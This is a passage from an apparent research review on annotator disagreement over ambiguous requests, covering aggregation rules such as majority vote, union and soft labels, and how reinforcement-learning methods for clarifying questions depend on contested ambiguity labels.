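Someone could object that this makes ambiguity sound more personal than it is. In "What is the capital of Georgia?", the name "Georgia" can mean the country or the American state, whether or not an annotator thinks of Tbilisi. On this view, the language and the facts determine which readings are legitimate, and many disagreements are oversights.

Lee and colleagues come close to this position. Their definition doesn't refer to any interpreter, and they criticise definitions based on a particular model because the verdict could change every time the model is updated. They would probably reject the World Cup example. A single reply can name both the host country and the cities, and neither answer makes the other false, so by their test the question has one reading.

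The objection is persuasive for questions like those about Georgia and the Simpsons. An annotator who forgot that Georgia is also a country doesn't necessarily have a different view of ambiguity. The objection also fits AmbiEnt's finding that people readily accept most readings once they see them.

This argument is less persuasive when the annotators have already considered the same readings. Surveys could establish what share of English speakers use "next Friday" for the nearer date, but not how large that share must be for the reading to count. Lee and colleagues' own test also depends partly on the asker. Two answers fail it if either would be irrelevant in a combined reply, and relevance depends on what the person wanted. For example, a hiker who asks where the oldest bristlecone pine is has little use for the name of the country.

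The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. If we specify who is asking, when, and what the annotator may assume, a question could well have a correct list of readings. Cole and colleagues can accept this, because their point is about questions without that context, which is how annotators usually see them.

### What further evidence could settle

To find out why two annotators disagree, researchers can show each of them the other's reading and ask why they left it out. If one annotator says she never thought of it, or that she misread the request, the disagreement will probably end there. If she says that nobody would mean it, she is making a claim about users, which researchers could check by asking people who sent such requests what they wanted.

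Context can also remove some disagreements. An annotator who can see the rest of the conversation, or who knows where and when the user was writing, has less to guess about. For an isolated request, researchers could at best estimate what share of users intend each meaning. If the split were 85% and 15%, for example, annotators would no longer have to guess it, but they would still have to decide whether 15% is enough to make the request ambiguous.

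Knowing what users wanted would only partly settle whether a rewrite is a new request. If hardly anyone who asked about the first quad jump wanted to know about the first woman to land one, few annotators would insist on that reading. If a tenth of them wanted to know that, one annotator could conclude that the question has two readings, and another could conclude that some people ask the wrong question.

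No observation can show that a 10% cutoff is correct and a 20% cutoff is mistaken, or that two places at different levels of detail are one reading. Researchers can get annotators to follow a rule in the guidelines, which should make the labels more consistent. But the rule would still be a choice, and a sensible choice would depend on what the labels are for, including how much trouble a wrong guess or an unnecessary question would cause.

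Nearly all of the examples here are factual questions, where checking an encyclopaedia can reveal a reading that somebody missed. Instructions to an assistant, such as "tidy up my inbox", often have no comparable source to check. Oversights might therefore explain a smaller share of the disagreements over instructions, and differences in cutoffs and imagined users a larger share, but none of these studies measured the shares for either kind of request.

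## What should count as ground truth when annotators split?

Most datasets allow only one label per request, so researchers need a rule for combining several verdicts into one. Suppose ten annotators each list every legitimate reading of "Move my dentist appointment to next Friday". Six list both the coming Friday and the one a week later, three list only the later date, and one lists only the nearer date. One of the six also lists a third reading, in which the user has already rebooked by phone and only wants the calendar entry moved.

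So six people consider the request ambiguous and four consider it clear. Any rule for combining their lists relies on a guess about why the annotators disagree, and a wrong guess biases the training data.

### One request under six rules

A majority vote labels the request "ambiguous" and doesn't record the four dissenting votes. The rule assumes that there is one right verdict, that each annotator is more likely than not to reach it, and that annotators make mistakes independently. These assumptions are reasonable for slips, but not when a second reading is hard to notice. If only 40% of annotators would notice it, most panels will vote "clear", so majority voting biases the data against subtle ambiguities.

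Researchers could instead take the union of all the lists. The request then has three readings, including the calendar entry, which only one person suggested. This assumes that anyone who left out a reading had missed it, which is probably right for the early *Simpsons* shorts, since some annotators have never heard of them. But a union also keeps every mistake and far-fetched reading, so it biases the data towards "ambiguous", and the bias grows with each extra annotator.

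Keeping only the readings that everyone found has the opposite bias. It treats a reading as illegitimate if even one person left it out. In this case nothing survives, because Ruth left out the nearer Friday and Tom left out the later one. Without Tom, the later Friday would be the only reading left and the label would be "clear". (AmbigQA's published counts, which use the shortest accepted list, lean the same way.)

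The table shows how often five independent annotators would produce the label "ambiguous" under each rule, assuming that everyone who notices a second reading notices the same one.

| Share of annotators who would list a second reading | Majority vote | Union | Found by everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1% | 23% | Almost never |
| 40% | 32% | 92% | 1% |
| 60% | 68% | 99% | 8% |
| 90% | 99% | Almost always | 59% |

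Whether a figure in the table is good or bad depends on why the annotators split. If the 5% in the top row answered by mistake, a union mislabels nearly a quarter of such requests. But if only they know a relevant fact, a union is the only one of the three rules with much chance of getting the label right.

An expert adjudicator might give the dentist request either label. Adjudication makes sense when there is a correct verdict and the expert is better placed to find it, as with slips, forgotten facts and misread instructions. But when annotators disagree about how unlikely a reading can be before it stops counting, the expert can only add another opinion. The labels will be more consistent, but they will all reflect the expert's opinion. They may also lean towards "ambiguous", because an adjudicator usually sees the readings others have found, and AmbiEnt's workers accepted nearly all the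 true readings they saw written out.

Dropping requests that split annotators treats the split as noise or the request as flawed, and it leaves a dataset of easy cases. If ambiguous requests split annotators more often than clear ones do, it also shrinks the "ambiguous" class, as happened when Lauriola and colleagues required unanimity.

The last option is a soft label, which records the share of annotators who gave each verdict. The dentist request would get 0.6 for "ambiguous" and 0.4 for "clear". This assumes that the ten annotators resemble the people whose judgment matters, and that every verdict deserves equal weight, including a careless one. Random slips pull soft labels towards the middle. If everyone thinks a request is clear but one annotator in ten ticks the wrong box, the label for "ambiguous" is 0.1 instead of 0, and a model trained on it learns to give an obvious request some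 chance of being ambiguous.

### Voting until one side has three

In *ECLAIR*, Murzaku, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a system that asks clarifying questions in an Adobe assistant for business data. To test it, they labelled 100 real queries that an automatic detector still flagged as ambiguous after software had rewritten them using the chat history. For each query, three annotators either wrote a clarifying question or entered "None needed". If they split two to one, a fourth annotator judged the query, and if that left the vote tied, a fifth broke the tie.

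Suppose each independent annotator would say "clarify" with probability 0.6. That side can win with the first three votes, or get its third vote from the fourth or fifth annotator:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6³ × 0.4 + 6 × 0.6³ × 0.4² = 0.216 + 0.259 + 0.207 = 0.683 (rounded)

A fresh panel would therefore label the query "clarify" 68.3% of the time and "none needed" 31.7% of the time. Two separate panels would agree on its label only about 57% of the time, not much better than the 50% expected from coin tosses.

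The extra annotators help little. A majority of three would choose "clarify" 64.8% of the time, and it would take about 40 annotators to reach 90%. In 28% of panels the first three annotators would agree, so the records wouldn't show that the query was contested. In another 35% the fifth annotator would make the decision. If the same person always filled that role, that person would settle every tied query according to their own habits.

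This instability limits how accurate any system can appear. On queries like this one, a system that always chose "clarify" would match the label 68.3% of the time on average. No system could expect to do better from the query alone, because the query doesn't show who was on the panel. If a fifth of a test set consisted of such queries and annotators always agreed about the rest, the best possible system would average 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 68.3%, or 93.7%. A system that scored noticeably higher would have been lucky or have learned the habits of those particular annotators.

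It is hard to say how close Murzaku and colleagues are to such a limit. They report how similar the annotators' clarifying questions were in meaning and wording, but not how often the annotators agreed that a question was needed, or how many queries went to a fourth or fifth person. In all their published examples, the annotators wrote nearly the same thing, yet even some of these look debatable. Murzaku and colleagues think that "Confirm if data is currently being ingested" needs a question about which data the user means, but someone could take it to mean any data.

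Their precision and recall figures do allow a rough check. They imply that the older method made the right decision on 66 of the 100 queries and the new system on 68. A different panel could easily reverse a gap of two. The figures also fit 72 queries that needed clarification for the older method and 74 for the new one, so unless there is a misprint, the two systems seem to have faced slightly different labels. The claim that matters most to Murzaku and colleagues is on firmer ground. Their system asked 5 unnecessary questions, compared with 22 for the older method, and unstable labels are unlikely to explain a difference that large. (It also failed to ask 27 necessary questions, compared with 12.)

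### Leaving out the doubtful cases

Zhang (2021) writes in *Towards More Robust Natural Language Understanding* that dataset builders usually treated items on which annotators disagreed as noise and removed them. Zhang calls this problematic because such items are common in the real world.

A recent example uses one person's doubts instead of a disagreement. Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues (2026), in *AMBISTEER*, wanted models that ask for clarification when a question about a photograph could refer to more than one thing. They took questions from a dataset called ClearVQA, whose makers had used a language model to blur questions that were originally clear. A master's student in computational linguistics then checked whether each of 1,928 questions really was ambiguous:

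| Label | Questions | Share | What happened to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 995 | 51.6% | Kept |
| Not ambiguous | 633 | 32.8% | Kept |
| Uncertain | 114 | 5.9% | Discarded |
| Poor quality | 186 | 9.6% | Discarded |

The student chose "uncertain" when she couldn't confidently decide between the first two labels, as with the question "What is sticking out from the side?"

Only one person judged each question, so the 5.9% measures how often the annotator was unsure, not how often other people would have disagreed. The rule removes questions that the annotator finds difficult, but keeps those on which two careful people would confidently give opposite answers. For example, Ruth would be sure that the dentist request is clear, and Owen would be just as sure that it's ambiguous. If either had been the only annotator, the request would have stayed in the data with that person's label.

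The student could also see the original, clear version of each question and its answer. Seeing these might have made the missing information more obvious, or made the intended person or object seem easier to identify than it was. A second annotator who saw only the blurred question would have helped show which effect occurred. Riedler and colleagues did use two annotators for another task, checking whether model responses contained a clarifying question, and found 97% agreement on 100 responses to ClearVQA questions.

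Discarding the doubtful cases removes the questions that the annotator found hardest from both the training and test sets. The ClariEdge results suggest that a model needs these examples in training to judge borderline questions. Without them in the test set, the score covers only questions that the annotator found easy enough to label.

Even so, the ambiguity classifier that Riedler and colleagues trained was right on only 77.2% of the ClearVQA test questions. They acknowledge that some labels may still be inconsistent. Depending on the model, between 72% and 95.5% of their system's behavioural errors on these questions coincided with a wrong prediction from the classifier. A second annotator might have agreed with the classifier in some of those cases, but with only one judgment per question, we can't tell how many.

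### The case for keeping the split

If disagreement were only noise, more annotators would bring researchers closer to a single right answer. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) tested this in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*. They took 500 sentence pairs from five existing datasets and asked 50 people per pair to rate how likely the second sentence was to be true, given the first, on a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". After removing unreliable raters and unusable answers, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

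For each pair, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski set aside ten ratings and fitted two statistical models to the rest. One used a single bell curve, as they would expect if there were one true answer and people missed it by varying amounts. The other could use several bell curves, to allow for separate camps. They checked which model better predicted the ten ratings. For most pairs, the models did equally well. When they differed, the model with several curves nearly always did better, so the camps also appeared in ratings that had not been used to fit the model. When people split into two camps, an average rating between them can describe a view that hardly anyone holds.

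Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, cites this study as finding plausible variation in at least 20% of its data. She prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the different views can't all be right. She accepts a single gold label for questions on which people overwhelmingly agree, such as "What is the capital of Italy?" But she argues that for much of language, aggregating labels throws away information and filtering wastes data. She asks researchers to release every annotator's individual labels, even if only for a small part of a dataset.

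A standard training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labelled verdict. Suppose a model gives "ambiguous" a probability of 0.6 for the dentist request. If the gold label is "ambiguous", the penalty is 0.51, and raising the probability to 0.9 reduces it to 0.11. With the soft label, the penalty is an average over both verdicts, weighted by the annotators' split. The same change then raises the penalty from 0.67 to 0.98, because the penalty is lowest when the model's probability matches that split.

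This overstates the problem slightly, because a model also learns from similar requests. If different panels of five labelled thousands of requests like this one by majority vote, about 68% would be labelled "ambiguous", and a model that couldn't memorise individual requests would predict a probability near 0.68. Majority voting therefore exaggerates a 60% majority without turning it into certainty. Larger panels make each label more stable but exaggerate the majority more, so with 40 annotators per request the model would predict a probability near 0.9.

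A model trained on single verdicts from many different annotators would learn the right figure of 0.6, even though each label alone is less reliable. Researchers with a budget for 1,000 verdicts can collect ten on each of 100 requests or one on each of 1,000. The second plan could be good enough for training, provided the verdicts don't all come from one person, but it would make a poor test set because nobody could tell which labels were contested.

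A soft label from a small panel is also imprecise. If six out of ten annotators call a request ambiguous, the share in the wider population could plausibly be anywhere from about 31% to 83%. With three annotators, the label can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

The evidence that soft labels produce better models was still limited when Plank reviewed it. Learning directly from individual labels had shown more promise with images than with language, and most papers that introduced such methods still tested them against single gold labels. That test suits these methods poorly because it gives a model no credit for predicting that four in ten people would disagree with the gold label. More recently, *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) examines the same division between methods that try to reduce variation and methods that embrace it, in settings where researchers choose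 which items to label next.

### Mistakes that survive in a soft label

Soft labels preserve annotators' mistakes along with their considered minority views. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) raises this objection for sentences like "She began the book", where the listener has to infer that she began reading it, or perhaps writing it. Annotators disagreed because some had difficulty imagining a different scenario. The paper argues that using the disagreements as data wouldn't help here, because typically only one label is correct.

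This also limits what Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's experiment can establish. Their test distinguishes stable camps of raters from random noise, but a stable camp can still be wrong. If four in ten people reliably fail to think of a second scenario, about four in ten new raters will miss it too. The test also doesn't work for yes-or-no labels, because six ticks out of ten look the same whether the raters form two camps or all ten are undecided.

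Asking the same annotators again would help to show whether they firmly disagree or are each unsure. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates the label each annotator believes is right from how consistently she expresses that belief. Suppose 60% of annotators firmly believe a request is ambiguous and the rest firmly believe it is clear. If asked again, everyone would repeat their verdict. Now suppose every annotator is unsure and has a 60% chance of saying "ambiguous" each time. Only 52% would repeat their verdict, although the soft label would be about 0.6 in both cases.

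VariErr's annotators reviewed their own work. For 188 of the 500 sentence pairs (37.6%), there was at least one label for which annotators had rejected every explanation they had written. The original soft labels for those pairs would therefore have given weight to a label that its own annotators no longer supported. Agreement rose from 0.35 to 0.50 once Weber-Genzel and colleagues removed the explanations that their own writers had rejected.

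Some of these annotators may have changed their minds for other reasons. During the review they saw everyone's explanations, and a person might drop a defensible minority view after reading three arguments against it. The review was anonymous, which should have reduced the pressure to conform. It also took each annotator about 15 hours, on top of about 26 for the original labels.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues seem right to see no conflict between removing errors and preserving variation. Many pairs still had more than one label after the review. For the dentist request, someone who had overlooked the nearer Friday would probably change her verdict after seeing it, while Ruth would keep hers. If two of the four dissenters changed their minds, the soft label would rise from 0.6 to 0.8, and the remaining 0.2 would be much better evidence of real disagreement.

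### Seeing a reading and meaning it

Even a soft label without errors may measure the wrong thing. The 0.6 is the share of annotators who see a second legitimate reading. An assistant that has to choose a date also needs the share of users who mean each Friday, which can be very different.

Suppose the ten annotators also say which Friday they would mean if they sent the request themselves. Nadia and Tom choose the nearer Friday, and the other eight choose the later one. Then 60% of the annotators see more than one reading, but only 20% would mean the less common one. If all ten learned that some people use the phrase differently, the 60% might rise to 100% while the 20% stayed the same.

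Annotators can also miss a reading that many users intend. In one example from Murzaku and colleagues, a user refers to "TEST", which is the name of both a dataset and a segment (a group of customers). An annotator who doesn't know about the segment will see only one reading, even if half the employees who type "TEST" mean the segment. When few annotators see a reading for this reason, their share reflects what they know and is a poor guide to what users want.

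Datasets seldom record what share of users meant each reading. *Clarify When Necessary* (2023), which studies when a model should ask for clarification, notes that none of the datasets it uses has labels for how likely each intent is. For AmbigQA, it estimates these likelihoods from the answers that annotators gave to the same questions in the original Natural Questions dataset. Each answer that matches one of AmbigQA's rewrites counts as a sample of that intent. This is closer to the users' share than a vote on ambiguity would be, because it records which reading people acted on. But the annotators weren't the people who had typed the questions into Google, and they may have chosen some answers because they were easiest to find.

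In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely each answer to a question is by counting how often text supports it. They took questions with several answers from the datasets AmbigQA and MAQA and searched English Wikipedia for passages that contained both a question's key words and a candidate answer. They then used a language model to check that each passage supported the answer. For "What is the name of one princess in Frozen?", they counted 188 mentions for Elsa and 91 for Anna, which gives probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33.

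Tomov and colleagues made these figures to test whether measures of a model's uncertainty can distinguish ignorance from a question with several correct answers, and the figures suit that purpose. The measures mostly fail the test. One widely used measure is based on how much a model's sampled answers differ in meaning. It ranked the model's errors correctly 73% to 91% of the time on questions with a single answer, depending on the model, but only 57% to 67% of the time on the AmbigQA questions, where guessing would give 50%. Tomov and colleagues also prove that a model's spread of answers isn't enough to distinguish the two cases. For example, a 60–40 split between the two Fridays may accurately reflect how people use the phrase, or it may result from the model's ignorance.

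The Wikipedia figures don't measure the share of users who mean each answer. Someone who asks for the name of one princess doesn't have Elsa or Anna in mind, and will accept either. The question has one reading and two correct answers, so it isn't ambiguous under the definition of a reading used for the dentist request. Tomov and colleagues explicitly exclude ambiguity that a clarification could resolve, which is the kind that matters for deciding when to ask.

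They argue that the probabilities should come from text because an ideal model with unlimited data would reproduce the frequencies in its training data, though they acknowledge nobody has shown that language models do this. Their counts from different collections of text were similar, which makes the figures a more reliable measure of what people write about, but that may differ from what users ask about. For example, the week a new film of *The Jungle Book* opens, most people who ask who voiced the snake probably mean the new film, while Wikipedia still has decades of material about the old one.

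The most direct evidence would come from users. When the assistant built by Murzaku and colleagues flags "TEST" as ambiguous, it displays a button for each possible meaning, and the user clicks one. A log of those clicks would show how often users mean the dataset and how often they mean the segment, but only for queries the assistant had flagged.

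## How do current training methods use ambiguity labels?

The effect of a contested label on a model depends on where the training method uses it. Most of the methods below use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes several attempts at a request, a reward formula scores each one, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Some reward formulas include the ambiguity label. Others are based on how well the model's answers match a list of reference answers, or on whether the conversation gave a simulated user what that user wanted.

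### A bonus for asking

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) presents a method called CIGAsk. In one example, a user with a table of tax figures for 2018 and 2019 asks "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?" without giving a year. The model can answer at once or ask a clarifying question first. If it asks, GPT-4o plays the user and replies based on a hidden intent, here the amount at the end of 2019.

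The model's final answer earns between 0 and 1 for its word overlap with the gold answer. CIGAsk then adds a bonus or a penalty that depends on the ambiguity label:

| | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Labelled clear | −0.3 | 0 |

This bonus is the same for a sharp question and a useless one, so a separate reward covers the question's content. A frozen copy of the model estimates the probability of the gold answer twice, once with the user's reply in the conversation and once without it. The information gain is the difference between the logarithms:

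IG = log P(gold answer, given the reply) − log P(gold answer, without the reply)

The question "Which period are you asking about?" gets the reply "as of December 31, 2019". If that reply doubles the probability of the gold answer, the information gain (IG) is log 2, or about 0.69. CIGAsk multiplies this by 0.3, so the question earns about 0.21. "Could you provide more context?" would earn roughly nothing, because it only gets the user to repeat the request.

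The training algorithm, GRPO, has the model attempt each request five times and compares each attempt with the group's average. Li and colleagues tested the full method and reduced versions of it on PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables and text:

| Version (7-billion-parameter model) | Asks when labelled ambiguous | Asks when labelled clear | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0% | 0% | 0.581 |
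| Full method | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |
| Without the ambiguity bonus | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.736 |
| Without information gain | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.744 |
| Without either | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.683 |

Most of the asking therefore comes from the bonus, which is the part that uses the label. This makes sense given how CIGAsk processes the information gain. It compares each question's gain with the average for other questions about the same request, so a good question earns more than a bad one, but asking in general earns nothing extra. (Each row comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences could be chance.)

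About 16% of PACIFIC's questions are labelled ambiguous. If that holds for the 1,952 test questions, the full method asked for clarification on roughly 270 ambiguous questions and 430 clear ones, so around three in five of its clarification requests were wrong according to the labels. Some were probably needless, and others may have concerned questions that a different annotator would have called ambiguous, but the paper doesn't distinguish between these cases. The same recipe on a different base model, Gemma-2-9B, asked for clarification on only 3.1% of the clear questions, so the reward doesn't always produce this many unwarranted requests by the labels' standard.

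### What another annotator would have changed

Li and colleagues also trained CIGAsk on Abg-CoQA. The dataset's kappa of 0.26 suggests, very roughly, that a second worker would confirm only a third of the "ambiguous" labels. For the other two thirds, the model receives a reward of 0.3 for asking, but it would receive a penalty of 0.3 if the second worker's label were used.

If a share p of annotators would call a certain kind of request ambiguous, and each such request in the training data has one annotator's label, the average bonus is 0.3p − 0.3(1 − p) for asking and −0.3p for not asking. Asking therefore earns 0.9p − 0.3 more on average, which is positive whenever p is above one third. The bonus seems to favour asking even for some requests that most annotators consider clear.

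But GRPO also divides each group's scores by their standard deviation, which can cancel the asymmetry. Suppose all five attempts at a request get the same answer score and two of them include a question. If the label is "ambiguous", the two that asked get +1.22 and the other three get −0.82. If the label is "clear", the signs are reversed. The two labels then have equal and opposite effects, so training favours asking only if p is above one half. When answer scores vary a lot within the group, the threshold moves back towards one third. For requests that 40% of annotators consider ambiguous, whether training favours asking could therefore depend on how much the answer scores happen to vary, which has little to do with whether users want a question.

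The answer score can sometimes outweigh a wrong label. If a request labelled "clear" has two readings, and asking raises the expected answer score by more than 0.3, the model still does better by asking. But the simulated user can only supply the missing detail if the dataset contains it, and dataset builders have little reason to record a more specific intent for a question they consider clear.

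Ambiguous questions may also count several times. AmbigQA has 10,036 training questions, 47% of them ambiguous, but Li and colleagues list 19,244 training examples from its data, 79% of them ambiguous. The most likely explanation is that each reading became a separate example with its own hidden intent. In that case, a question that annotators wrongly split into four readings would contribute four examples that reward asking for clarification.

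Li and colleagues acknowledge that the bonus reflects annotators' judgments of ambiguity, so the model may serve some groups of users less well if they phrase things differently. They advise developers to adjust the size of the bonus for their own users, which would change how strongly the labels affect the model but wouldn't correct any of them. They also suggest replacing the labels with an estimate based on how much the model's sampled answers differ. But Tomov and colleagues proved that this spread can't separate ambiguity from ignorance, so a model trained this way might learn to ask users about things it doesn't know.

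### Labels that enter through the data

A reward formula can depend on judgments of ambiguity even if it contains no ambiguity label. For *SpeakRL*, Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues (2025) built a synthetic dataset of 25,000 conversations about tasks such as booking a restaurant. They added ambiguities to existing dialogues and marked the turns where the assistant should ask for clarification.

The reward has two parts. The model receives up to 1 for producing its reasoning and a clarifying question in the required format, and a further score from another language model that judges the question, partly on whether it targets ambiguous or missing information. So the program that generated the conversations determines where a question belongs, while the score for the question depends partly on the judge model's own interpretation of ambiguity. If people wouldn't notice a planted ambiguity, the model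 can still receive the format reward for asking about it.

Acikgoz and colleagues report that success on a standard set of booking tasks rose from 25.6% to 46.2%, which suggests that planted ambiguities can teach a useful habit. The result is less informative about requests whose ambiguity is disputed, because each ambiguity was put there deliberately.

### A perfect score on when to ask

*When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, 2026) describes a trained model that asked a question in all 782 ambiguous test episodes and in none of the 1,701 unambiguous ones. This result is much better than CIGAsk's on PACIFIC, but the task is also much easier.

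The episodes come from SIMMC 2.1, a dataset of conversations in virtual shops. A user might ask "What size is that jacket?" in a room full of jackets. The model receives a list of the objects the user could mean and can ask about attributes such as price or brand before it names one. If the dataset marks the reference as unambiguous, the list contains only one object. As Khebour and Krishnaswamy themselves point out, the model can therefore decide whether to ask by checking whether the list has more than one entry.

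An "oracle" that knows the right object generated the model's training examples by repeatedly picking the question that best narrows the list of candidate objects, until only one is left. The SIMMC 2.1 annotations already mark which references are ambiguous, so the oracle only determines how many questions are needed and what they should be about.

In this environment, an episode needs a question only if the user could have meant more than one jacket. Nobody could contest the label once the possible jackets were listed, but somebody had to decide before training began which jackets the user could have meant. If an annotator thought that "that jacket" obviously referred to the one the user had just tried on, the list would have one entry, and the data would not show that a colleague saw two possibilities.

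The study still helps explain weaker results elsewhere. Without training, the same base model asked a question in 51.9% of the unambiguous episodes and failed to ask in 73.9% of the ambiguous ones. Most of its questions were offers to do something else, such as adding an item to the cart. After training on 150 episodes, it made very few mistakes about when to ask. Language models of this size can thus learn to predict an ambiguity label almost perfectly when the input determines it. When a model trained on AmbigQA or Abg-CoQA does much worse, at least part of the reason may be that the request doesn't contain enough information to predict the annotator's decision.

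Khebour and Krishnaswamy also trained a small component to choose between asking and answering, using a reward with no ambiguity label. Naming the right object adds 1 to the reward, naming the wrong one subtracts 1, and each question subtracts 0.1. With two equally likely jackets, a guess averages 0, while one well-chosen question followed by the right answer yields 0.9. The component followed the rule of asking while more than one candidate remained in over 99% of its decisions. It learned this rule from the outcomes, but only because it also received information about how many candidates were left.

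### Paying for a list of readings

When a request is ambiguous, an assistant can list the interpretations it sees and answer each one, instead of asking the user to clarify or guessing. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata train a 4-billion-parameter model to give up to five interpretations of a request, each with its own answer.

Saparina and Lapata's training data contains one or more reference answers per question and needs no explicit ambiguity labels or written interpretations. Their method treats a question as clear if it has one reference answer and ambiguous if it has several. They point out that several answers often arise naturally when annotators disagree.

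This method picks up hidden disagreements like the one between Ruth and Tom over the dentist request. If each of them supplied a date, the request would have two reference answers and the model would learn to offer both. But the method can't distinguish a second reading from a mistake, so if Tom had misread the calendar, his wrong date would count as another reading.

The reward first pairs the model's answers with the reference answers, one to one, so that the total similarity is as high as possible. For questions with several reference answers, the reward is recall:

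recall = total similarity of the matched pairs / number of reference answers

For questions with a single reference answer, it is precision:

precision = similarity of the matched pair / number of answers the model gave

Rewarding recall encourages the model to find every reading, while rewarding precision discourages it from inventing extra ones. The training algorithm is DAPO, a variant of GRPO. It compares 16 attempts at each question and skips the question if they all score the same.

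One of the paper's examples is a conversation about who ruled Silesia. After a question about Bohemia's rule, the user asks "What other state ruled it?" The reference answers are Greater Moravia, the early Polish state and the Holy Roman Empire. The table shows how the reward changes if annotators miss some of these, assuming each answer either matches exactly or not at all.

| Reference answers | Formula | Model lists all three states | Model lists only the Holy Roman Empire |
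|---|---|---|---|
| All three | Recall | 1 | 0.33 |
| Polish state, Holy Roman Empire | Recall | 1 | 0.50 |
| Holy Roman Empire | Precision | 0.33 | 1 |

If annotators overlook Greater Moravia but record the other two states, the model isn't penalized for mentioning it. Recall ignores extra answers, so the model has no reason to leave out a correct reading that isn't in the reference, or even an absurd one. If annotators record only one state, the formula switches to precision, and the same reply, which names all three states, drops from full marks to a third. Questions with two readings are most at risk because a single omission causes the switch.

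Annotators can also make the opposite error and add a spurious second answer to a clear question. A model that gives only the correct answer then scores 0.5, and it can raise its score to 1 by also giving the spurious one.

Some annotators would say that the Silesia question has one reading and a three-part answer, since the user asked for another state and all three qualify. Lee and colleagues' test would probably classify it the same way. The recall formula still works quite well in that case, because listing all three states is a good reply under either view. Contested labels do less harm here than in CIGAsk, where the model must either ask or stay silent.

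### How often each label counts

Saparina and Lapata used Abg-CoQA, which has 741 ambiguous and 5,727 clear training questions, and Ambrosia, in which the model answers by writing database queries. They repeated the ambiguous questions until there were three for every clear one. If they kept all the clear questions, each ambiguous question in Abg-CoQA appears about 23 times as often as a clear one, including any question that only one unusually suspicious worker flagged.

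The repetition has a large effect on the model:

| Abg-CoQA test questions | With repetition | Without repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous questions with every reference answer found | 61.0% | 15.5% |
| Precision on ambiguous questions | 53.5% | 81.3% |
| Precision on clear questions | 40.7% | 82.1% |

The model mostly gives one answer without the repetition, but with it gives roughly two answers to a typical question labelled clear in the dataset. Saparina and Lapata call this a bias towards extra interpretations, and argue that when safety matters, it is better than silently choosing the wrong interpretation.

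Some of these extra answers could be correct readings that the annotators missed. If the kappa of 0.26 is representative, a second worker would have flagged as ambiguous nearly 500 of the 5,727 training questions labelled clear, and the test questions are presumably similar. Nobody seems to have checked how many of the extra answers a person would accept, so the 40.7% may understate the model's precision. The difference is unlikely to be large, though, because the second worker would have flagged less than a tenth of the clear questions.

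The reward for Abg-CoQA is also sensitive to wording, because it measures similarity by word overlap. "Poland" and "the early Polish state" have no words in common, so a model that interprets the question correctly but words the answer differently can score zero.

The trained model found every reference answer for 74.1% of ambiguous questions on Ambrosia, where a program can run each query and compare the results. A much larger model from the same family, given only instructions, did so for 18.3%. On a second database benchmark that wasn't used in training, the figures were 49.1% and 38.2%. The smaller gap suggests that the trained model partly learned what Ambrosia's creators count as a reading, though it also seems to have learned to look for alternatives more generally.

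### Judging a question by what follows it

Companies often train assistants on the preferences of raters, who compare possible replies to the same message and choose the better one. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect that this discourages clarifying questions. A rater who sees a complete answer beside a question will tend to prefer the answer, even if it assumes something the user didn't say.

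One proposed method uses "double-turn" preferences. Each annotator replies to the clarifying question according to what they had in mind, sees the model's next response, and only then judges whether the conversation gave them what they wanted. The score of a clarifying question or a direct answer is the share of annotators who end up satisfied.

"Who is the highest paid football player?" could be about soccer or American football. Suppose three annotators mean soccer and one means American football. A direct answer about soccer satisfies three of the four, so it scores 0.75. If the model asks which sport they mean and then answers everyone correctly, the clarifying question scores 1 and is preferred. If all four mean soccer, both responses score 1, and Zhang and colleagues break the tie in favour of the direct answer to avoid needless questions.

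Each annotator judges only whether the final answer is the one they wanted, which is much easier to agree on than whether "football player" is ambiguous. Annotators with different intents don't have to agree, because the method adds up their results. The result from someone who meant American football still counts, whereas a majority vote on the best reply would have excluded it.

The method also accounts for whether the model can answer correctly once the user replies. If the model can name the best-paid soccer player but gets American football wrong even after the user specifies it, asking a clarifying question and answering directly each satisfy three annotators. The method breaks this tie in favor of the direct answer, whereas an ambiguity label would have trained the model to ask.

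### Simulated annotators

Zhang and colleagues simulated the annotators from the answers in NQ-Open, the source of AmbigQA's questions, so no human judged these conversations. They created one simulated user for each distinct answer, and a language model wrote that user's reply to the clarifying question.

For each of about 65,000 training questions, they generated six clarifying questions and ranked them by how many simulated users got the expected answer. For the version that can choose whether to ask, they added a direct answer to the ranking. They then used DPO, an algorithm that takes pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one.

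They tested the models on AmbigQA with an F1 score that compares the model's answers to all the simulated users with the answers those users expected. With Llama 3 as the base model, a system that always asked a clarifying question scored 36.5 after double-turn training and 30.9 when an ordinary reward model, trained on single replies, ranked the questions instead. For two other base models, the difference was 4 to 5 points.

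Learning when to ask was harder. The Llama 2 version that could choose whether to ask agreed with AmbigQA's ambiguity labels on 53.7% of questions, compared with 52.1% for asking at random equally often. A separate model trained on the labels agreed on 59.0%, but using its decisions gave a slightly lower answer score (23.9 against 24.3). These models are several generations old, but the comparison still shows that a model can match the ambiguity labels more closely without giving users better answers. However, both scores are close to the 23.4 from asking at random, so these results aren't strong evidence that the outcome-based method had learned when a question is worth asking.

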